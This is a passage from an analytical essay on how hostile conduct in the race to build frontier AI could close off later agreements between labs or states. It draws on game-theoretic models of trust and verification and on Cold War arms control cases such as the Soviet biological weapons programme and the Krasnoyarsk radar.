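# Conduct in AI competition that closes off later cooperation between labs or states

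## How conduct today limits what rivals can agree later

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors are racing to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The American and Chinese governments treat the race as a matter of national power. These rivals may one day want to agree on rules for the race, such as a cap on the computing power used for training or a common set of safety tests. In those negotiations, each would remember how the other had treated it, and each could check on the other only by means that their earlier conduct had left intact.

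A foreclosing act makes a later agreement between rivals impossible or much harder, in addition to the direct harm it does. Much of what competitors do to each other does not affect later talks.

Several kinds of conduct in AI competition could limit later agreements. A lab or state can race covertly, advancing a capability while promising or appearing to hold back. It can also sabotage a rival's project, deliberately damaging or slowing it by cyber, physical or other means. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to train it. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, captures some of the same value without access to the weights. Employees who change jobs take secrets with them. If rivals allow inspections, either side can use them to spy.

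That last possibility matters because nearly every serious proposal depends on verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Some methods, such as inspections, need the other side's help. Others use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors that work without entering the other's territory.

Arms control has by far the longest record of adversaries trying to limit their competition, but agreements have been rare. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

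### Four ways to close off a deal

An act can prevent later agreement by changing what others believe about the actor's intentions, destroying the means of verification, turning domestic politics against a deal, or leaving nothing worth trading.

Conduct today can limit later agreements by changing what rivals believe about each other. A government that catches its rival running a secret programme revises its estimate of what the rival wants, and the new estimate may be wrong. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misread the opponent's motives. The change in beliefs depends largely on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act with enough confidence to accuse them. An intrusion that nobody can trace doesn't change anyone's view of a particular rival, though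 it may make the victim warier of all of them.

Damage to trust in verification can outlast the dispute that caused it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor that could let others check claims about what the chip has done. Such a chip is useless to a state that suspects its designer of building in a backdoor. As a precedent for such suspicion, they cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They propose that rivals design the hardware together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the device lock itself whenever the processors' outputs differ. Either remedy adds expense and work to a negotiation, and suspicion makes one necessary even if it is unfounded.

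A leader who wants an agreement also needs domestic support for it. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on adversaries' breaches and keeps observing agreements long after the adversaries have stopped (NIPP, 2026). Whether or not the complaint is fair, it draws on real violations, and opponents of the next treaty can cite each new one. Some leaders also welcome evidence of violations. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* notes that domestic political structures often encourage leaders to promote distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their own rule.

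An agreement is an exchange, and even without ill will, a lab or state can act in ways that leave one side with nothing worth trading. A lab cannot offer a rival access to its model in return for restraint if the rival has already copied the weights. And if one side secretly finishes building a capability while the other is preparing to negotiate over it, they have little left to discuss about it.

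### Trust as a probability

Political scientists have studied how much a hostile act changes beliefs, and when the change is large enough to matter, in their work on the security dilemma, in which states that want only safety arm against each other out of fear. In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argues that even states content with the status quo struggle to reach shared goals when there is no sovereign above them.

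Two simple games illustrate the difficulty. In each, two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate (for example, by keeping an agreement) or defect (by breaking it). Each number is the value one side places on an outcome.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| This side defects, the rival cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
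| This side cooperates, the rival defects | 0 | 0 |

A side with prisoner's dilemma preferences does better by defecting whatever its rival does. Two such sides both defect and each receive a payoff of 1, although each would have received 2 if both had cooperated. In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, a side prefers cooperating with a cooperative rival to exploiting it, so its only reason to defect is fear that the rival will.

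Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, analysed how states can reassure each other when neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. Kydd calls a rival trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trust is then a state's estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy, which a government can hold about an enemy without feeling any warmth towards it.

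Suppose a side has assurance preferences, and its trust, p, is the probability it assigns to its rival being trustworthy. Suppose also that trustworthy rivals cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect. Cooperating yields 3 against a trustworthy rival and 0 against an untrustworthy one, for an average of 3p. Defecting yields 2 and 1 respectively, for an average of 1 + p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 1/2.

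Now suppose trust starts at 0.7, well above the line, and the side catches its rival in an act that 20% of trustworthy rivals and 80% of untrustworthy ones commit. Out of 100 rivals, 70 are trustworthy, and 14 of those commit the act. The other 30 are untrustworthy, and 24 of those commit it. So 14 of the 38 rivals that commit the act are trustworthy, and trust falls to 14/38, or about 0.37, which is too low for the side to keep cooperating.

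Ordinary spying lowers trust only slightly. If 80% of trustworthy rivals spy and 90% of untrustworthy ones do, the same arithmetic shows that 56 of the 83 rivals who spy are trustworthy, so trust falls to about 0.67. The loss of trust depends on how much more often untrustworthy rivals commit an act than trustworthy ones do, not on how much harm the act causes. A ruinous theft of a kind that everyone attempts may leave trust almost unchanged, while a small breach of an explicit promise can end it, because a well-meaning rival would hardly ever commit one.

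Verification that catches cheating early lets the side that kept the agreement respond before it has lost everything. Suppose this raises the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 0.5. Cooperation is then worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p), which is better than defection whenever p exceeds 1/3, so the side whose trust had dropped to 0.37 would still sign. More generally, if that payoff is s, the threshold is (1 − s)/(2 − s), which falls towards zero as s approaches 1.

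An act can also foreclose a deal without changing what either rival believes about the other's intentions. Two rivals with trust of 0.4 can agree while verification works. If an act discredits the verification, the threshold returns to 1/2 and they can no longer agree, even though their trust hasn't changed. Repeated offences are worse still. A second act like the one that cut trust from 0.7 to 0.37 would lower it to about 0.13, and verification would then have to raise s to roughly 0.85 before cooperation made sense.

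Kydd concludes that the offender can win trust back through costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state will risk for the sake of mutual cooperation but an untrustworthy one will not. Kydd (2001) applied similar reasoning to NATO enlargement in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, where states more committed to cooperation were more willing to meet the conditions of membership.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's argument as a two-round game, with a smaller deal before the main one. Its payoffs are those in the table with one subtracted from each. The stakes of the first deal must be high enough that an untrustworthy rival won't behave well just to cheat later when more is at stake, but low enough that a trustworthy rival will take the chance. For trust below 1/2, these payoffs put the range between 2p and 2p/(1 − 2p), as a multiple of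 the main deal's stakes. At a trust of 0.37 the range is wide, running from about three-quarters of the main stakes to well above them. At 0.13 the first deal must be worth between roughly a quarter and a third of the main one. A suitable first deal always exists in theory, but after two bad acts the negotiators have little room for error in choosing it.

When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, players who would have gained from cooperating did use the signals, and middling stakes worked best, as Kydd's model predicts. But cooperation was markedly rarer than predicted, and low initial trust reduced it even where the model implies that it should not. These players began with low trust, whereas other experiments have studied trust that was broken. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss early damage to trust by arguing that rational rivals can always repair it.

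### When checking reveals too much

Even if verification can make up for lost trust, rivals usually do not agree to much of it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off, in which enough openness to prove compliance may also reveal secrets or targets.

In their model, one state might arm and another might respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. A deal needs enough openness for monitoring to deter cheating. This minimum is higher when cheating would succeed quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. For example, a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a novice, and a limit of zero warheads needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred. But openness also gives the monitoring state an advantage in a fight, and past some maximum, that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the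 agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is below that maximum.

The history they examine fits this reasonably well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could see them. They reached no agreement on air forces. Civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few arms it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. Agreement came after several changes, including an American sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned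 type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Past conduct can raise the minimum inspection one side needs or lower the maximum the other will accept. Before the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme, and it went on concealing weapons work for years afterwards. American analysts then treated a lack of evidence as what they would expect from a skilled deceiver, so only extremely intrusive inspection could have reassured them. But according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, which gave Iraq good reason to refuse such inspection. They conclude that no deal was viable, even though Iraq had by then suspended its weapons programmes.

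AI looks like a hard case on this account. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to curb military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian benefits. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and an inspector with enough access to tell which may also be able to learn how the model works, or even copy its weights. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, so an earlier abuse of inspection would make this remedy harder to agree on too.

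### When a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

The example so far assumes that at least one side prefers mutual restraint to winning. Whether that holds in AI depends on the stakes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition under which it does in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They imagine two identical countries, one of which is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means a system that can replace people at most or all economically and militarily important tasks.

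Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone therefore improves its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c to the shared danger. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When it is less than c, the race is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60, or 12. Both countries race if the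 loss from the shared danger is 10, but they could both hold back if it is 15.

Two rivals could both hold back, provided each expects the other to. The RAND payoffs imply that a country should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival doing so above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, where the numerator is the gain from not holding back and c is the cost. With a gain of 12 and a cost of 15, the threshold is 0.8, which requires a lot of trust between adversaries. If both believed that the cost was 36, the threshold would be 1/3. Agreement about the danger can therefore reduce the trust they need.

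Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns along the way. If p now stands for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given period, the model multiplies the temptation to accelerate by (1 − p)/p before comparing it with what a country gains from restraint in the meantime. That factor is 1/9 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5, so the rewards of a working relationship count for less as AGI comes to seem closer. Because the game ends when AGI arrives, rivals who wreck that relationship in the early years cannot count on having many later rounds to rebuild it.

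The model is deliberately simple. Both countries know all the payoffs and see the danger in the same way, and the model leaves out sabotage, which RAND has modelled separately. Because the countries have complete information, it also leaves out what stealing an AI model would suggest about the thief. Read literally, the condition even makes theft look helpful, because if the loser can steal the winner's AI model, the loser's payoff (B) rises towards the winner's (A) and there is less to race for.

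### Interests instead of trust

A well-established objection to this focus on trust is that states sign agreements that serve them and break those that do not, whatever they think of each other. An essay on the international relations website E-IR attributes such a view to Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, who would have negotiators look for terms that benefit both sides and leave trust aside. NIPP is harsher, mocking the idea that hostile opponents would limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the milder point that both sides must be open in principle to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

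Much of this holds in the example. If both rivals have prisoner's dilemma preferences and face each other only once without verification, no amount of trust produces cooperation, so conduct that lowers trust closes off nothing that was available. At the other extreme, Coe and Vaynman write that with sufficient monitoring "there is no need for trust". This is the case where s reaches 1. Detection is so fast that keeping an agreement the rival has broken is no worse than having none, and the threshold falls to zero. An act that undermines verification would then do far more damage than one that only harms a reputation.

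Trust still matters for two reasons. Trust in Kydd's sense is an estimate of the rival's interests, and a government uncertain of those interests has to infer them from evidence that includes the rival's past conduct. Coe and Vaynman's argument also implies that one side often cannot safely accept monitoring good enough to replace trust entirely. With weaker monitoring, the sides still need some confidence in each other.

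Vaynman similarly argues that states won't sign arms control agreements when they are confident that an adversary will cheat in secret. An agreement becomes possible when they become less sure, typically because of political upheaval in the rival state, and then only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate on limiting arms. The two countries signed the intermediate-range missile treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks the advisers' uncertainty probably helped. They only needed to be unsure whether the Soviet Union would cheat, and a new betrayal that autumn could have convinced them that it would.

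## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first arms control treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and secretly violated it from the day it came into force in March 1975.

The treaty followed a unilateral American decision, announced in November 1969, to end the US biological weapons programme. The United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up such weapons, proposed a ban. The British draft covered research and included on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection under any treaty until 1986, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University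 of Maryland. Under the treaty, a state that suspected a violation could only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Weapons work in civilian laboratories

At the end of 1971, a few months before governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decision largely to an alliance between scientists and generals. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West in genetic engineering and thought the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The general in charge of biological warfare needed a reason to keep the programme going, because some colleagues thought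 nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Much of this account rests on interviews with scientists, because the Soviet papers on the decision remain secret.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and veterinary products as cover for weapons work. Smithson (2025) estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole programme had about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, with roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Its scientists developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and spliced genes from one pathogen into another. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. According to Leitenberg, by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and had at least seven standby factories, which together could start producing thousands of tons within a year of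 an order.

Accounts of the weapons themselves conflict. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, described plans to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles, and Smithson accepts his account. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. The bombs and spray tanks he could confirm were for medium-range bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

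The programme stayed hidden partly because its equipment also had civilian uses. Fermenters can make vaccines, beer or anthrax, much as a data centre can serve customers or train a secret AI model. Smithson notes that weapons laboratories have few distinctive features on the outside, so satellites are little help in finding them, and that peaceful and military work are almost as hard to tell apart from inside the building.

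Each Biopreparat institute also had layered cover stories, known as legends. The outermost was that the institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Staff with some clearance were told that they were developing defences against American germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 people had this clearance, according to slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research from CISSM (2013).

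Other governments had nothing to check these stories against, because the treaty didn't require members to list their laboratories or past work. In 1975 the Soviet Union stated that it had no biological weapons. When members later agreed to exchange voluntary declarations, the Soviet ones described a purely defensive programme. Foreign governments had no right of inspection, so they couldn't enter a suspicious building to check the claims.

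In April 1979, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores through a ventilation system after staff failed to replace a filter, and dozens of people downwind died. Officials blamed contaminated meat and moved the patients to a military hospital, and workers bulldozed or repaved large parts of the site. Smithson reports that by March 1980 American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a doctor who had learned of symptoms that eating infected meat could not explain.

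The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were harming the treaty and détente. Soviet officials were still defending the meat story abroad in the late 1980s. The Americans had good grounds for suspicion but could not settle the question.

### The American deception

Soviet officials often claimed that the United States was cheating too, and American intelligence had given them a reason to believe it. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army tried to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. The best-known part, Operation Shocker, mainly concerned chemical weapons. But after the 1969 announcement, the Americans used a double agent to pass on a false message that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. CISSM's slides link the biological deception to people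 including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the message only in early 1971, and the Americans stopped sending it by the middle of that year.

The deception could have influenced Soviet policy, because Soviet leaders were deciding on the programme's expansion in the same period. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas went further in their 2012 history of the programme, writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, 2012, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*).

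Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. No informant had heard of the false message, and it does not appear in the available Central Committee papers. Its absence from the papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision.

A better reason for doubt is that the programme had enough support without the message. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and the generals feared falling behind American technology. KGB officers routinely told weapons scientists, without offering evidence, that the United States had a secret programme. In 1972, a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons laboratory as its conversion to cancer research was beginning, and complained that the visit was superficial.

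The deception therefore probably did not cause the violation, though it may have strengthened an existing suspicion and influenced some of the anthrax work. It was still self-defeating, because the United States had given up its weapons first, which was close to the costly signal that Kydd describes, and its own agencies then told the Soviet Union that the signal was false.

### Defection and admission

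Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990 and offered to settle the matter without publicity, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev.

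According to Leitenberg, Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and the Soviet foreign minister to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. CISSM describes this as the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty signed since the Second World War. Yeltsin banned the programme by decree and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but left them in their posts. Alibek defected that autumn with broader knowledge of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had.

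### The trilateral inspections

Gorbachev had let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes the visits from the perspective of a British microbiologist who took part in all of them. Long negotiations over the terms gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one site, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's old institute said the milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, later confirmed the deception.

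In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a fuller process. Russia committed to accept visits to any non-military biological site and to open its military laboratories. In October 1993 and January 1994 the visitors saw four civilian sites, one for the second time. At three of the four, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling munitions.

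Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. A Soviet team had already toured four American sites in December 1991. It saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had mothballed its weapons programme. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably had not compromised commercial secrets, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

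The process broke down before anyone visited the Russian military laboratories. Russian negotiators demanded detailed rules and definitions before any visit, and they also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but the Russian presentation that followed in October 1994 fell far short of what they had expected. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply.

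Leitenberg holds Russia responsible for destroying the talks. Kelly agrees that Russian secrecy was a major cause, but adds that Western governments lost the will to continue because they had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

The deception also damaged managed access, a method that later inspectors might have used. It lets a host cover equipment or withhold documents that inspectors do not need to see. Kelly found that it works only with a high level of cooperation, because inspectors rely on the host's explanation to judge what is hidden. Once the explanations had proved false, even a legitimate restriction was likely to increase suspicion.

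### Why the verification protocol failed

Exposure of the Soviet programme at first made a stronger treaty more likely. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes built international support for action, and that in 1994 the treaty's members agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol that would add declarations and inspections. The talks began in 1995. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes would make it acceptable. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had already backed the text.

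In the US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley mainly argued that inspection would not work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and inspectors would see only a nearly random sample. Even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information. Mahley also argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. For example, a drug factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its layout can reveal how it achieves its efficiency. This was an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, since Mahley thought the draft protocol already revealed too much and that no amount of openness would catch a cheat.

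Most of these objections would have applied even if the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty. Biological laboratories would still have had both peaceful and military uses, and American companies would still have had secrets to protect. The United States had blocked similar negotiations in 1991, before Yeltsin's admission, because it considered the treaty practically impossible to verify. American officials already knew Pasechnik's story by then, so Soviet cheating may also have influenced that decision, but the argument about the number of laboratories does not depend on anything the Soviet Union did.

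The United States had also been secretive about its biodefence research. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on American projects that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic sources who said that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. When American officials publicly accused other countries of cheating that November, some delegates suspected that the officials wanted to avoid questions about the American research.

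Soviet and Russian conduct contributed in more specific ways. Russian inspectors went to Pfizer because Moscow had insisted on reciprocity, and Kelly says the industry's hostile reaction contributed to the American decision of 2001. Russia also tried to weaken the protocol during the talks. Ward reports that it proposed setting an amount of each pathogen that a facility could hold and still be presumed innocent. It wanted to exclude evidence from defectors and opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, although a defector and an outbreak had done most to expose the Soviet programme. When the Americans raised Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation repeated the story about tainted meat.

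Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because they required consensus and states such as Iran were demanding an end to Western export controls. The wide support for the final draft counts against this. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported suspicions that some delegations had endorsed the draft to gain easy political credit, expecting the United States to reject it.

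The protocol probably failed mainly because of the American objections and, to a lesser extent, the Soviet deception. The deception had also created much of the demand for a protocol, so its overall effect on those talks is hard to judge. It did far more damage to the trilateral process, in which the Western governments wanted inspections but Russia kept them out of the most important laboratories.

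### What survived

The treaty remained in force. On the day of the American rejection, Mahley told reporters that its 143 members were still bound by it, according to the US State Department. American and European aid helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work and gave Western governments the access they needed to confirm the change. Leitenberg found that almost no weapons expertise or material had spread to other countries. Several of the inspectors later used their experience in Iraq.

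But members still had no way to check on each other. In December 2001, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the United States demanded an end to the protocol group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration. The following April, the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, which hampered an American programme to reduce the danger from Russia's old weapons complex. The treaty gained a small support unit in 2007, but Dando and Whitby (2025) still thought members were unlikely to strengthen it quickly.

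In 2002, Kelly doubted that any existing inspection procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. Kelly thought Russia would have to give a full account of its past and current work, which, according to CISSM, it had still not done by 2013. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

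## Two Soviet breaches that did not end arms control

The Soviet Union broke two other arms control commitments during the Cold War and later signed a major treaty with the United States each time. It ended a nuclear test moratorium in 1961 and signed a partial test ban in 1963. In 1989 it admitted that a radar station in Siberia violated a treaty on missile defence, and in 1991 it signed START, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

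### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop, and no inspectors checked that they had.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. American officials had advance word through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, and replied about two hours later. The tests began on 1 September, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 40 over the next two months, mostly in the atmosphere. In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), John F. Kennedy put the largest at 58 megatons, but later estimates are closer to 50.

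A series that size takes months to prepare. According to minutes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the CIA scientist Herbert Scoville thought the logistics had probably begun in the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up in the far north in July. Design work had continued since 1958. None of this broke the moratorium, which covered only explosions. The Americans were angry that Soviet diplomats had kept negotiating in Geneva during the preparations.

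The CIA (1961) thought the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. Moscow had expected its threats there to win concessions, but the West responded with military preparations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also said the generals were pressing for tests. American intelligence could not rule out secret Soviet tests during the pause.

Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. In the March 1962 address he announced that atmospheric tests over the Pacific would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a complete test ban with effective verification. He said the Soviet series had not produced nuclear superiority but had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of further work. He added that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

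Kennedy also argued, on practical grounds, that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing experiments that might never take place, so a pause favoured whichever country was secretly getting ready to end it. But his refusal did not rule out every pause, and in January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks were under way. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) said the United States would stay ready to resume and would not again accept "an indefinite moratorium".

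### Banning only the tests that were hard to hide

The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect outside the testing country's borders. Sound from an underwater explosion travels across oceans. An underground test mainly produces seismic waves, and with the instruments of the time a small one was hard to tell from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. They never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

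This did not stop either country from secretly preparing to break the agreement. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had called such preparation the most worrying thing about a test ban. But underground testing kept the American weapons laboratories at work, so they would no longer be idle if the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing.

Neither side complied perfectly. American and Soviet underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, and American officials regarded the Soviet leaks as "technical violations." According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both countries public criticism. Each could detect the other's lapses and judge them too minor to dispute.

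In September 1961, days after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to give up such tests. The idea behind the treaty therefore came before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which is often used to explain it. The crisis may well explain the timing, since it brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to reduce the danger.

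The treaty may also have been easy to sign because neither side gave up much. By 1963 both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and both could continue underground. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes both the end of the moratorium and the shape of the treaty to pressure for testing on both sides. The treaty addressed radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons.

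Kennedy and Khrushchev were in office for both the breach and the treaty, so new leadership cannot explain the recovery. The Soviet Union also could not undo the breach, because its scientists could not give back what they had learned. The United States responded with its own tests, and the two governments then settled for a ban that each could check from outside the other's territory. The breach made the United States unwilling to rely on an open-ended promise, but it probably did not prevent a complete ban, because the dispute over inspections was older than the breach.

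### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Its purpose was to stop either superpower from protecting its whole territory, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

A nationwide defence needs very large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. The treaty therefore allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but one far inland is better placed to direct a defence. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, explained the rule to Soviet colleagues in 1988 by saying that each country would see the other's defence coming because these radars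 took so long to build.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report named after the nearby settlement, estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Satellites had missed it until July 1983, but the outside of the buildings would not be finished until about 1986, so national technical means still gave years of warning.

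The analysts also concluded that the radar was meant for early warning. Its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the antennas of the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences leaned back 25. In January 1986 a senior CIA official, Robert Gates, told Congress that the station was "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, and Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that some analysts doubted its value for missile defence. The radar's location violated the treaty whatever its purpose, but it posed less military danger than the political row suggested.

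The Soviet motive seems to have been largely cost. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon on the blog Arms Control Wonk, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts. The military wanted to fill a gap in its radar coverage to the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had harsh weather and lacked the necessary infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose one inland. If anyone asked, they could say that the radar tracked objects in space, which was partly true.

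### Six years of denial

Soviet officials told that story for years, although some of them knew it was false. Katayev (1986), an adviser on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress tour the site, and their photographs confirmed what the Americans already knew about the radar.

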